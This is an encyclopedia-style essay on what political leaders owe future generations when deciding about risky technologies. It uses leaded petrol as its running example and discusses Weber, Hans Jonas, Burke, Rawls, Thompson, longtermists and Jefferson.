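# Political leaders' responsibility for long-term technological risk

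## What does it mean to hold political leaders responsible for technological risk?

Political leaders decide which technologies a country permits, funds, restricts or forbids. The effects of some of those decisions outlast the leaders who made them, and the worst may fall on people not yet born. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about what leaders owe these people and how much power a leader may use on their behalf. Nuclear weapons made the dispute urgent and the most capable AI systems have revived it, but it can arise over any technology whose harms come long after its benefits.

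Leaded petrol is a clear example. In the early 1920s General Motors and its subsidiaries began promoting tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stops engines from knocking. Motorists benefited as soon as they filled the tank. The first warning also came early, when workers exposed to the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill. Most of the sick had convulsions and five died, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. A month later the US Treasury Department and the Public Health Service held the hearing that decided the additive's future, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.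 After a brief pause, manufacturers went back to adding lead.

Voters in the 1920s could not have punished President Calvin Coolidge, or anyone else, for the harm leaded petrol did in later decades. Coolidge left office in 1929 and died in 1933, while worldwide use of leaded petrol peaked in the 1970s and 1980s. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* includes an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost roughly 824 million IQ points in total to lead, and that more than 170 million of them had childhood blood lead levels above the one that worried doctors at the time.

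Leaded petrol illustrates much of the subject's vocabulary. It was a *long-term technological risk*, the chance that a technology causes severe harm that is irreversible or lasts for generations. It produced an *externality*, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Refiners and motorists gained from the sale, while children who lived beside roads breathed the exhaust. Refiners also faced a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by carrying on. A refiner who gave up lead alone would have risked losing customers to rivals who kept it. But leaded petrol was never an *existential risk*, which is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone.

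### What a leader did, and what a leader has in their care

Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* distinguishes several meanings of "responsible" using an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In the example, a sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship, but always blames the winter storms. As captain, he is responsible for his passengers from the moment he takes command. He is also responsible for the wreck because his conduct caused it. Doctors find him responsible for his actions because he is sane and can control what he does. Finally, he is legally responsible, since the courts convict him of negligence and hold him liable for the loss of life and property.

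Two of these senses matter most for political leaders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes *retrospective* responsibility, which concerns judging someone for what they have done, from *prospective* responsibility, which concerns what someone has in their charge, as a parent has a child. In ordinary speech, people use the same word for both. For example, when people say that the United States has a moral responsibility to help Ukraine, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, they mean that it ought to help, not that it is to blame for anything.

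The two senses of responsibility differ widely when harm is slow to appear. Leaders usually can't be blamed for damage until it shows, by which time they may be dead, but their duty of care applies on the day they make the decision. A leader can also fail in that duty without causing any damage. A captain who drinks through the voyage and reaches port by luck has still neglected his passengers. Likewise, a minister who approves a dangerous technology without proper scrutiny has failed in his duty even if it happens to turn out well.

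Legal accountability means having to answer to a court or another body that can impose a penalty. It differs from blame, and either can exist without the other. Johnson explains that under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. An official who lawfully approves a product may deserve a good deal of blame for harm that appears forty years later, even though no court will ever hear the case.

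The word "responsibility" became established in modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government, where it described a government answerable *to* the people. Future generations, meaning people not yet born, cannot hold a government to account in this way. They do not vote or bargain, and, as Hans Jonas (1972) pointed out in *Technology and Responsibility*, the culprits will be gone by the time they can complain. So if leaders have a responsibility towards them, it has to be a responsibility *for* people to whom the leaders will never answer. Such a responsibility makes sense, since a parent has one towards a baby, but leaders' responsibility for future generations lacks the usual means of enforcement.

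### Why single out leaders?

Chemists developed the additive, companies sold it and motorists burned it. The usual reason for assigning politicians a special share of the responsibility is that high office gives them law, force, public money and the power to make treaties, a combination that no scientist or firm has. Henderson could warn about the additive and General Motors could have stopped selling it, but neither could dictate what every refinery in the country put in its fuel.

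The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of where this power comes from in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Modern states, he argued, took soldiers, money and buildings from nobles and other private holders and put them "under a single head". Weber's state has a strong form of *central power*, which is authority in one office, government or world body that can compel everyone else to comply. For example, a national agency has central power if it can order all refineries to remove lead.

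Such power would be difficult to use through force alone. It works better with *legitimacy*, people's acceptance that whoever gives an order has the right to give it. A refinery manager who obeys a lead limit because a lawful agency set it, and would obey even if the fine were small, treats the agency as legitimate. Weber thought people accept authority on three main grounds: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, or belief in the validity of law.

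The end of leaded petrol in America shows how legal power can let a government act on a risk before experts agree about it. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to regulate lead in petrol on health grounds. It read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. Few published studies supported the agency at that point. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the official who drafted the rule had trouble finding scientists who would back it in public.

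It would be unfair to judge the officials of 1925 as though they had the Clean Air Act. Still, a lack of power does not always end a leader's duty of care. A leader with too little authority to protect the public can at least ask the legislature for more. Most of the disagreement starts over how much more to ask for.

Modern technology gives another reason to hold political leaders responsible. Johnson notes that engineers on large projects often work on parts of a system that none of them fully understands, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. Whoever sets the rules for the whole project is at least easy to identify. Weber made a similar distinction within government. He thought a civil servant's honour lies in conscientiously carrying out orders, even those that seem wrong, while the honour of a "leading statesman" lies in a personal responsibility that he cannot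 hand to anyone else. (*Statesman* is the older literature's word for a holder of high political office, of either sex, whom people judge by how well they use the office for the community's lasting good.) On this view, a minister who approved leaded petrol on expert advice would still be responsible for the decision.

Holding leaders responsible does not relieve scientists and firms of whatever duties they have. Leaders also have less control than their titles suggest. Weber stressed that a leader depends on followers and staff, whose motives limit what the leader can achieve. It therefore seems fairer to scale leaders' responsibility to their actual power. The president of a country that makes the technology has a great deal of power over it, while the prime minister of a country that only imports it may be able to do little more than set customs rules and attend conferences.

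### Weber's two ethics

Once we know who is responsible, we still have to decide how to judge them. Weber addressed this problem in a talk to students in Munich after Germany's defeat in the First World War, and his answer is still the usual starting point. He contrasted two ways of acting. A person following an *ethic of conviction* ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the standard English translation) does what is right in itself and does not answer for the consequences. A person following an *ethic of responsibility* must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions.

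Weber's example was a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Weber said this man would be unmoved if shown that his action would strengthen his enemies and deepen the oppression of his own class. If things go badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God. A politician who follows the ethic of responsibility cannot shift the blame this way, because he must account in advance for people's ordinary failings and has no right to presume that they are good or perfect.

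A minister who acted on conviction alone could have approved leaded petrol because trade should be free, or banned it because nobody may poison the public, with a clear conscience either way. Weber's responsible politician would have asked what refiners, motorists and doctors were likely to do. Refiners would sell as much as they could, and doctors would struggle to spot a poisoning with no sudden onset. Henderson had said roughly this in April 1925, so the harm was foreseeable at least in outline. But one expert's forecast is not proof, and a fair judge would have to ask what a careful official could have known at the time, leaving aside what later blood tests showed.

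The test has weaknesses over long periods. Read literally, it rewards officials who never ask questions, because they foresee very little. Weber would presumably not have accepted ignorance as an excuse, since he demanded that politicians take a trained and relentless view of reality, but he did not spell out a duty to investigate. He also believed that the final result of political action regularly bears little relation to what anyone intended, which is a deeper problem for the test. If that is true over a few years, the problem must be worse over fifty. The most workable reply is probably to judge leaders by how they dealt with the range of outcomes that looked plausible when they decided, whichever of them later occurred.

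Weber was writing about war and revolution, and he insisted that the decisive means of politics is violence. His point also applies to technology, because restricting it requires compulsion through inspections, fines, and in extreme cases police raids or threats against another state. By his standard, a leader is responsible for the foreseeable damage caused by a ban as well as the damage caused by the banned technology. Weber added that no ethical system can establish when a good end justifies dangerous means.

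Weber thought politicians needed conviction too. He was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for consequences and yet, at some point, refuses to go further. He concluded that the ethics of conviction and responsibility are "supplements", and that only someone who has both is fit for politics. A leader may foresee that cheap fuel today means damaged children in forty years, but foresight doesn't settle how much those children count. For Weber, the cause a politician serves was a matter of faith, and he offered no argument that it must include the unborn.

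### Duty, power and restraint

People arguing about dangerous technology tend to conflate three questions: who has a duty to prevent the harm, how much power that duty requires, and what restrains that power once somebody has it. A typical argument is that because a technology could ruin the future and leaders must prevent this, leaders must have whatever power prevention requires. This conclusion follows only if nothing milder would work and the power would not do comparable damage. Opponents can make the reverse mistake, reasoning that because such power would be intolerable, the duty cannot exist.

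A person can combine the answers in several ways. A ruler may hold enormous central power and owe nothing to future people, or use all of it for people now alive. One can also consistently accept a duty to future people while rejecting such power. The sociologist Daniel Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, does roughly this in his reading of Jonas, who thought that a benevolent technocracy might protect the future better than liberal democracy could. Chernilo values the duty to future people, which on Jonas's own account includes giving them the chance to govern themselves. He argues that if self-government is worth that much, one should not judge today's democratic decisions so harshly.

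This shows that the position is coherent, but not that it would work. Chernilo grants that Jonas was perhaps right to doubt whether democracies can restrain themselves. The history of leaded petrol can support either man. The American government acted against it through a statute and a regulatory agency, without needing a dictator, but took 47 years to get from the hearing of 1925 to the proposal of 1972. Lead was also a fairly easy target, because refineries made leaded petrol in bulk and sold it openly. Controlling a technology that a few people could misuse in private might require much more intrusive powers.

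If it does, the question of restraint becomes harder, and Weber's lecture helps only partly because he dwelt on restraints within the politician, namely devotion to a cause, a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion. He knew how easily these fail, and warned that vanity turns the pursuit of power into "personal self-intoxication". The external restraints are courts, legislatures and elections. Elections pose a particular problem because the vote that lets citizens remove a bad leader also gives every leader a reason to prefer benefits that arrive before polling day. Longer terms or fewer elections might encourage leaders to plan further ahead, but they would also give citizens fewer chances to remove a leader who used the extra time badly.

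## Why did Hans Jonas give statesmen a special duty to future generations?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought that anyone in high office must serve one cause, the continued existence of humanity, whereas Weber had left a politician's choice of cause to faith. Jonas was a Jewish philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger in Germany. He emigrated in 1933, when Heidegger joined the Nazi party, and later fought in the British army (Franzini Tibaldeo 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). His main work on ethics, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. German readers were already growing alarmed about pollution and nuclear weapons, and environmentalists made the book a standard reference, though they read it selectively, according to Theis (2019) in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*.

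Jonas argued, roughly, that modern technology has made humanity's survival depend on collective decisions, and that anyone with power over something valuable and vulnerable has a duty to look after it. Since governments have the most power over those decisions, he concluded that their leaders carry the largest share of the duty.

### How technology lengthened the reach of action

Jonas began his 1972 lecture with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at man, who ploughs the earth year after year and drags fish from the sea in nets. On Jonas's reading, the Greeks could admire all this without worrying because it left the earth and the sea unharmed. Human beings could wreck their own cities, but cities had always risen and fallen, and the damage stayed within the human world.

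Jonas thought earlier ethics suited these conditions. "Love thy neighbour" and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means both assume that the person who acts and the person affected are alive at the same time. Acting well took little expertise, and Kant believed that an ordinary person could work out their duty without any science. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for harm that appeared generations later.

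Jonas's history is a little too simple, since farmers had ruined soils and hunters had wiped out species long before the steam engine. But he needs only the weaker claim that no earlier society could have ended human life or altered the whole planet, which seems right.

In Jonas's account, modern technology is different because its effects spread across the world, accumulate and often can't be reversed. Each new effect also changes the conditions for the next decision, so past experience becomes a poorer guide. Meanwhile, people's ability to make things outpaces their ability to predict what those things will do. He therefore treated ignorance of the consequences, which had once been an excuse, as a reason for restraint.

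Jonas (1981) argued in *The Concept of Responsibility* that technology has changed the nature and scope of human action. Since an ethics has to match the kinds of action it governs, he concluded that we must review our ethics and revise it where necessary. This argument establishes only that the old rules may need replacing, not what should replace them.

### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas used Kant's categorical imperative as a comparison. Kant asked people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. A lying promise fails this test, because if everyone made lying promises, nobody would believe them. Jonas argued that a generation that used up the world for its own enjoyment would pass, because the idea of humanity coming to an end involves no contradiction. He granted that Kant's further principle, respect for persons as ends in themselves, has real content,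 but he listed it among the rules that assume the people concerned are alive at the same time.

Jonas's rule, the *imperative of responsibility*, requires that the effects of an action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Stated negatively, it requires that the effects not be "destructive of the future possibility of such life". He also put it more bluntly: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

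The word "genuine" makes the rule cover more than extinction. Jonas worried about technologies that would keep people alive while taking away something that made their lives human. His examples in 1972 included giving schoolchildren drugs to make them learn, calming aggressive people by electrical stimulation of the brain, and redesigning human heredity. A government that made its population permanently docile would break the rule even if it killed no one.

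This leaves the problem of who decides what counts as genuine. Jonas's answer, in a passage that Chernilo quotes, was that the priority is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities" and not to preserve any particular image of what people should be. That helps in extreme cases, but it gives much less guidance on something like a drug that extends life to 150, which Jonas discussed at length and declined to condemn outright.

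Jonas's imperative applies to public policy, whereas Kant's addressed the individual, who imagines what would happen if everyone did the same. Jonas thought that only the actions of a whole society have effects on the scale that concerned him. For example, one motorist using leaded petrol did almost no harm, but all of a country's motorists together did a great deal. This is the first reason the duty falls mainly on political leaders.

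### Duties to people who do not exist

Jonas defended two duties to the future. The more familiar one concerns people who will be born anyway. In a passage in *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (Harper's, 2007), he observes that these people will not have asked to exist, and that they will have a right to accuse us if we have spoiled the world or the human constitution for them through careless and avoidable acts. Although they can hold only their parents responsible for their existence, they can hold distant ancestors responsible for the conditions they live in. A child with lead poisoning in 1970 arguably had such a complaint against the officials who let manufacturers resume adding lead in the 1920s.

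*On the Outcry of Mute Things* (Tiarsmith, 2013) describes a paradox that arises if we have duties only to people who will exist. We would do wrong by leaving our successors a depleted world, but not by depleting it so badly that they are never born, because nobody would be left to complain.

Jonas also defended a duty to make sure that future people exist at all. Philosophy World Democracy's *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) traces this duty to a non-reciprocal responsibility towards the "Idea of Man". Jonas could not base it on a right to be born, because he accepted that what does not exist has no claim to exist. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can take responsibility for anything, so responsibility would disappear if they did. Jonas concluded that everyone's first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible.

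### The parent and the statesman

Jonas used parenthood as his model of responsibility without reciprocity, because parents do not feed a newborn in exchange for anything. He described the care of offspring as "so spontaneous that it needs no invoking the moral law", and regarded it as the original case in which people both have a responsibility and feel it.

In Chapter 4 of the book, Jonas pairs the parent with the statesman and says their responsibilities share three features. Both are *total*. A parent is responsible for a child's food, schooling and character, whereas a swimming teacher is responsible only for what happens in the pool. A head of government is similarly responsible for a community's safety, livelihood and much else. Both are also *continuous*, because the needs of a child or a country don't stop when the parent or leader takes a holiday. And both are directed to the *future*.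 A parent cares for a three-year-old partly for the sake of the adult she will become, and a leader has to think about the community's life after the next budget.

A parent's responsibility is natural, because it comes with the child whether or not the parent feels ready, while a statesman takes on responsibility by seeking office. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* calls the statesman's responsibility "supererogatory or self-chosen", where *supererogatory* means beyond what duty requires. Nobody has to become prime minister, so someone who campaigns for the job has little reason to call its burdens unfair.

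The pairing also connects the two senses of responsibility that matter for leaders, having something in one's charge and answering for what one has done. Jonas noted in 1981 that the two senses are related and don't merely share a word. Someone who has charge of something knows they may later have to answer for what they did, or failed to do, while they had it.

Jonas held that statesmen must, whatever else they do, leave their successors able to practise responsible politics. He defined the duty this way, rather than as planning a set number of years ahead, because prediction lags behind technical power. No minister can know what people will want or need in two centuries, and one who tried to plan their lives would probably do it badly. But he can be sure that they will need the ability to govern themselves responsibly. A later government can repeal a foolish tax, but it cannot reverse extinction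 or easily undo an entrenched dictatorship.

Jonas himself qualified the comparison with parents. Parents shape their children in lasting ways, but their influence is less final because each child is a new beginning with a will of its own. There is no comparable chance to start again once a technology has altered the whole planet.

This minimum standard rules out only the worst decisions, so a leader could meet it and still do a great deal of damage. The American officials who allowed leaded petrol met it, because other officials were able to act against leaded petrol half a century later. They may still have failed in the ordinary duty not to spoil the world for people who would be born anyway.

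The parallel between parents and statesmen is weakest when it comes to feeling. Parents usually love the child they are raising, but ministers cannot know the people who will be born in 2150, so Jonas turned to fear to take the place of parental love.

### The heuristics of fear

Jonas's *heuristics of fear* is a method of imagining what could be lost in order to discover what must be protected. In 1972 he had doubted that fear could do this. He said fear works for dangers close enough to hit us but fails for distant ones, which usually start small and look innocent. He thought awe of the sacred might do better, but that religion no longer had the power to supply it. By 1979 he had decided that people could and should cultivate the missing fear on purpose, by picturing the distant harm and letting the picture affect them.

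Jonas's method rests on a claim about how people come to know their own values: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Few people could define human freedom precisely, but most would be horrified by a plan to drug a generation of children into obedience. From that reaction, they learn that they value something the plan would destroy.

Jonas went on to argue that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, decision-makers should give priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis". The main reason is that a government that holds back unnecessarily can usually gain the benefits later, while one that ignores a correct warning may have no chance to recover. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) links this to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The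 US Environmental Protection Agency relied on similar reasoning when it proposed to regulate lead.

Fear is an unreliable guide to danger. People fear sharks more than cars, and politicians have often frightened the public for their own purposes. The best reply, which Franzini Tibaldeo finds in Jonas, is that fear only gives people a motive to take a danger seriously, and someone still has to find out whether the danger is real.

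Warnings of this kind are also hard to check. Jonas wrote that a prophet of doom speaks to prevent what he foretells. The summary of his chapter *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to be "a Cassandra in reverse", whose warnings people would believe and whose prophecies would therefore turn out false. But if the disaster never happens, the public can't easily tell whether the warning worked or was mistaken. A leader who relies on such warnings should at least say in advance what evidence would show that the danger was smaller than feared.

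### Gambling with humanity

Jonas concluded that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity or its essential character. A person may bet their own savings and perhaps their own life, but not what belongs to others without their agreement, and future people cannot agree to anything. In his view, even a statesman at war, who may have to risk a great deal to save his nation, may not use means that could destroy humanity.

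To see what is distinctive about the rule, suppose that a new technology has a 99% chance of bringing large gains and a 1% chance of ending humanity. People usually assess such a choice by its *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In this example, one unit stands for all the good in the lives of everyone now alive, and the lives of future people would contain another 1,000 units. If the technology works, it doubles the good in the lives of those it benefits.

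| Whose good the calculation counts | Gain (99% chance) | Loss (1% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 1 | 1 | +0.98 |
| Everyone, but only people alive now benefit | 1 | 1,001 | −9.02 |
| Everyone, and future people benefit too | 1,001 | 1,001 | +980.98 |

The calculation favours going ahead in the first and third cases and refusing in the second. It favours refusal only when the loss is more than 99 times the gain. Including future people doesn't guarantee caution, because they may also benefit. Under Jonas's rule, a leader would refuse in all three cases, even if the gains were a thousand times larger.

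The two approaches differ most in the third row. A defender of expected value can say that refusing denies future people an enormous benefit in the name of protecting them. Jonas would answer that people who live without the benefit can still find another way to get it, and that no benefit, however large, compensates for human extinction.

Jonas's case is stronger when such gambles are repeated, because a society that accepts one on these grounds has no obvious reason to refuse the next. If each carries an independent 1% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving ten is about 90%, and the chance of surviving 69 is about 50%. An expected-value calculation can allow for this only if it covers the whole series, and governments and firms usually assess technologies one at a time.

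### Does an "ought" follow from the existence of life?

So far the argument has assumed that humanity's existence is valuable. Power alone doesn't create a duty; my power to crush a pebble doesn't oblige me to protect it. Jonas knew he needed a theory of value, and he tried to base it on nature.

Theis reconstructs the steps of Jonas's argument. A hammer has a purpose, but only in the mind of whoever makes or uses it. A law court, by contrast, is a court only if its members themselves act for the sake of justice. A cat lies in wait for a mouse in order to catch and eat it. The cat has no plan in the human sense, but it feels a need that drives the whole sequence. Jonas concluded that purposes exist in nature independently of human opinion, and that nature therefore already contains values, because things can go well or badly wherever there are purposes.

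Next, Jonas claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Anyone who argues that purpose is worthless has a problem, because arguing is itself purposeful. He concluded that a world with purposes is better than one without, and that beings who can recognise this ought to preserve such a world.

The standard objection is David Hume's argument that no statement about what *is* the case yields a conclusion about what *ought* to be. A successful hunt is good for the cat and bad for the mouse, but neither fact determines what a bystander should do. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis also strives to survive, and hardly anyone thinks that we owe it our help. Jonas has shown at most that a person who argues against purpose has purposes. It doesn't follow that anyone must ensure that there are more purposes after we are all dead.

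Most commentators are unconvinced by the metaphysical foundation of Jonas's theory. Theis considers it both the most distinctive part of the theory and the most problematic. Chernilo finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in Jonas's direct appeal to nature. Jonas himself conceded in the book that a duty towards what does not yet exist may be impossible to justify without religion.

There are two serious replies, and one comes from Jonas himself. Dinneen emphasises that Jonas described his basic axiom as an *argumentum ad hominem*, which in its older sense means an argument from what one's opponent already accepts. On this reading, he was asking people who live as though some purposes are worth having to be consistent about it. That is much less than a proof, but it applies to nearly every politician.

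In the other reply, Tiarsmith judges Jonas's argument untenable but thinks the conclusion still holds. He argues that if any moral principle is binding, it must also require us to preserve the conditions in which it can apply, including the existence of people. This is neater than Jonas's version, but I doubt many critics would accept it as it stands.

A doctor has a duty to treat patients but no duty to make sure there will always be patients. Tiarsmith would presumably answer that morality as a whole is different from a single professional duty. The dispute would then be about whether a world without morality would be worse or merely empty.

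The damage to Jonas's argument is limited. The duty he describes to people who will be born anyway requires only the ordinary belief that it is wrong to harm others carelessly. He needs his metaphysics for the further duty to prevent extinction, and other moral theories may support that duty better.

### Does the comparison treat citizens as children?

Parents decide for small children because the children can't decide for themselves. If a statesman resembles a parent, he might seem entitled to decide for citizens in the same way, which is paternalism.

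Jonas compares a statesman's duty to a parent's in its breadth and duration, but a duty of care doesn't automatically bring a parent's authority. He notes that a baby doesn't choose its parents, whereas a statesman seeks his office from his equals. A trustee who manages money for an absent owner also has wide duties but no right to give the owner orders.

In the comparison between statesmen and parents, the unborn fit the role of the child much better than living adults do, because they depend entirely on decisions they cannot influence, whereas living adults can speak, vote and object. Good parents also aim to make themselves unnecessary, as a statesman does when he leaves his successors able to govern themselves.

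These replies defend the analogy better than they defend Jonas's politics. To protect future generations, a leader may have to overrule living adults, and the analogy doesn't show how far he may go. Jonas was willing to consider tyranny and even deception for this purpose. Dinneen rejects the charge that this made Jonas an eco-authoritarian, but a reader can accept the duty of care and still reject these methods.

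### What if holding back is dangerous too?

The ban on gambling is simplest to apply when refusing is safe, but often it isn't. Suppose humanity faces a 2% chance of extinction from a natural pandemic, and a new technology would remove this danger but create a 1% chance of extinction by accident. Read literally, the ban forbids the technology and leaves humanity facing twice the risk.

Jonas partly answered this in his discussion of wagers. He thought that people could justify taking a great risk to avert a terrible future, but not risking everything to obtain a splendid one. He complained that most technological gambles are of the unjustified kind, since people undertake them to improve on a life that is already tolerable. The pandemic technology is meant to avert a disaster, so its risks are much easier to justify than those of a technology that merely makes people richer.

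But this concession changes the rule, because "never gamble" cannot guide a choice when every option puts humanity at risk. The sensible course is then to take the option with the lowest risk of extinction. To do that, leaders have to compare probabilities, including the poor and disputed estimates that Jonas hoped to avoid relying on. The rule becomes less simple, though it still forbids accepting a higher risk of extinction for the sake of prosperity.

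Jonas's rule also needs a threshold. With enough imagination, someone can describe a path from almost any invention to catastrophe, and a government that acted on every such story would have to forbid medical research along with weapons. A workable version would require a credible mechanism for the harm. Jonas gave no figure for how likely the harm must be, and any figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

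The exception for rescues is easy to abuse as well. A company that wants to sell a dangerous technology, or a minister who wants to build it before a rival country does, has an incentive to describe it as the only protection against something worse. Before accepting that claim, a leader following Jonas would want evidence that the threat is real, that the technology would reduce it, and that no safer remedy is available. Even then, delay will usually hurt some people, who may be alive now and able to vote.

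## Does the duty hold without Jonas's philosophy?

Most commentators reject Jonas's argument that nature itself obliges people to keep humanity going, so a leader's duty to future generations needs another basis. Four other arguments support a similar duty, but they differ in how demanding that duty is, and one could allow gambles that Jonas would forbid.

### Trustees and savers

The oldest of the four treats a country as something that each generation holds for the next. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke attacked the revolutionaries for behaving as though France were theirs to remake. He agreed that society is a contract, but not one that the partners can dissolve when they please, as they could a partnership in "pepper and coffee". He thought the state's aims, which for him included science, art and virtue, take many generations to achieve,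 and concluded that the partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living.

*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Burke calling the living "temporary possessors and life-renters", people who hold an estate only for their lifetimes. They may live off the estate but may not "commit waste", the legal term for damage that lowers its value to the next holder, such as selling the topsoil. Burke also thought of political office as a trust. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), he described a representative's judgement as "a trust from Providence" and held the representative answerable for abusing it.

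This gives leaders a strong reason not to ruin what they inherited. But the unborn can't agree to a partnership or contribute to it, and Burke relied on a divine order to hold the partners together. He also invoked respect for inheritance to defend the property of bishops and princes. A reader who shares neither his faith nor his politics can still accept the rule against waste, but that rule offers little guidance on whether leaders must make the future better than the present.

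The American philosopher John Rawls tried to work out how much each generation should save for the next. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be or which generation they belonged to. His *just savings principle* was hard to derive from this thought experiment. In *Representing Future Generations*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2010) explains that self-interested people in that position have no reason to save, because their ancestors have either saved or not, and nothing they choose can change that. He adds that assuming they care about their children and grandchildren doesn't help much, because such concern fades too quickly over the generations. Rawls later required them to choose a principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. That works better, but it relies on fairness rather than self-interest.

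Rawls's principle has two stages, according to Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*. A society first accumulates enough capital to sustain just institutions. After that it only has to maintain this base, and any further saving is generous but not required. The second stage matters most for dangerous technology. A rich country may owe its successors no extra wealth, but a leader who risks the basis of just institutions for faster growth seems to break the rule. But Rawls was writing about savings, and his principle gives no figure for how much risk is too much. It also binds a whole generation, and leaders have a special part in it mainly because they set taxes and public investment.

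### Keeping self-government possible

Thompson starts from the democratic principle that people bound by laws should have a voice in making them. Future citizens will live under some of today's laws, and giving more people the vote cannot help those who don't exist yet. He therefore proposes *democratic trusteeship*, under which the living act as trustees of the democratic process. The trustees should try to ensure that future citizens keep "competent control" over their collective decisions, which requires institutions that let a majority form a settled and informed judgement.

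In the weaker version of the principle, present citizens must leave their successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as they have. Thompson models this on John Locke's rule that a person may take land from the common stock if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In the stronger version, each generation must give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own.

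The result is close to Jonas's demand that statesmen leave their successors able to practise responsible politics, but it needs no theory of purpose in nature. The principle clearly forbids a leader to build a surveillance system that would let one party rule for ever. It would mostly not forbid leaded petrol, because people poisoned as children could still vote as adults, although enough damage to children's minds would eventually affect voters' judgement. Because the principle assumes that there will be future citizens, it justifies a duty not to entrench a dictatorship better than it justifies a duty to prevent extinction.

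### The weight of numbers

Longtermists, who think improving the very long-term future is of enormous moral importance, make a larger claim. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill argue that future people have the same moral value as present people and will probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one. Governments spend more than $25 trillion a year and are the best available means of solving large collective-action problems, yet elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. John and MacAskill conclude that aligning governments' incentives with the interests of future generations should be a moral priority.

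A sense of duty would not be enough by itself. John and MacAskill point out that ministers may lack information about the future or concern for it. Even those with both may work in institutions that reward quick results. They therefore recommend changing the institutions, for example by requiring legislators to publish the long-term effects of their bills. Their most radical suggestion is an upper house of randomly chosen citizens, whose pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out decades later.

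The argument from numbers needs only modest assumptions to condemn a pollutant that will injure people who will exist anyway. To count extinction as the loss of billions of future lives, one must also believe that it is bad for possible people never to exist. That belief has awkward consequences: Thompson notes that a rule to maximise total welfare implies that the population should keep growing even if everyone's standard of living falls greatly.

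Large numbers of future people could also outweigh almost any interest of the living. John and MacAskill would guard against this with constitutional rights and a lower house that represents people alive now. A longtermist who relies on expected value could accept the kind of gamble with extinction that Jonas ruled out.

### Voters who never agreed to pay

A solicitor who gave her client's money to needy strangers would probably lose her licence. Elected leaders seem to be in a similar position, because living voters chose them and pay the taxes, and may never have authorised any sacrifice for people living in 2150.

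Burke told his voters that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up to please them. On this view, a leader doesn't have to follow voters' instructions, but Burke's argument doesn't settle whose good the leader's judgement should serve.

A better reply is that voters can't authorise a government to do what they have no right to do themselves, such as poisoning other people's children to save money on fuel, just as a client can't authorise her solicitor to forge a will. This reply supports a duty not to harm others, but not a duty to be generous to them.

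The conflict is also smaller than it looks. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney distinguishes governments' duty to protect the long-term interests of people now alive from their responsibilities to future generations. A child born this year may well be alive in 2100, so much of what protects the unborn also protects present citizens.

The voters' objection still has force against some sacrifices, those that would benefit only the unborn. Thompson considers democracy's attention to the living partly a virtue, because it protects them from zealots who would sacrifice a generation for a distant ideal. A leader who wants people to give something up for the future should argue for it openly and accept that they may refuse.

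### Does the earth belong to the living?

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson set out a principle that seems to release the living from any such duty, because if they owe nothing to the dead, perhaps they owe nothing to the unborn either. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He argued that no debt, law or constitution should last longer than that, because the majority behind it would be gone.

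The word "usufruct", however, limits what the living may take, because it means a right to use property and take its produce without using it up. Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoese lenders, paying no interest for 19 years and then 12.5% a year for ever, and spending the money on food and drink. He denied that the next generation would have to pay. Monticello's *Generational Debt* interprets his principle to mean that each generation may take only as much as it can fairly use before it dies. So the principle protects the unborn. Lasting pollution, such as lead in soil, is worse than the Genoese loan because a later generation can't escape it as it could a debt, by refusing to pay.

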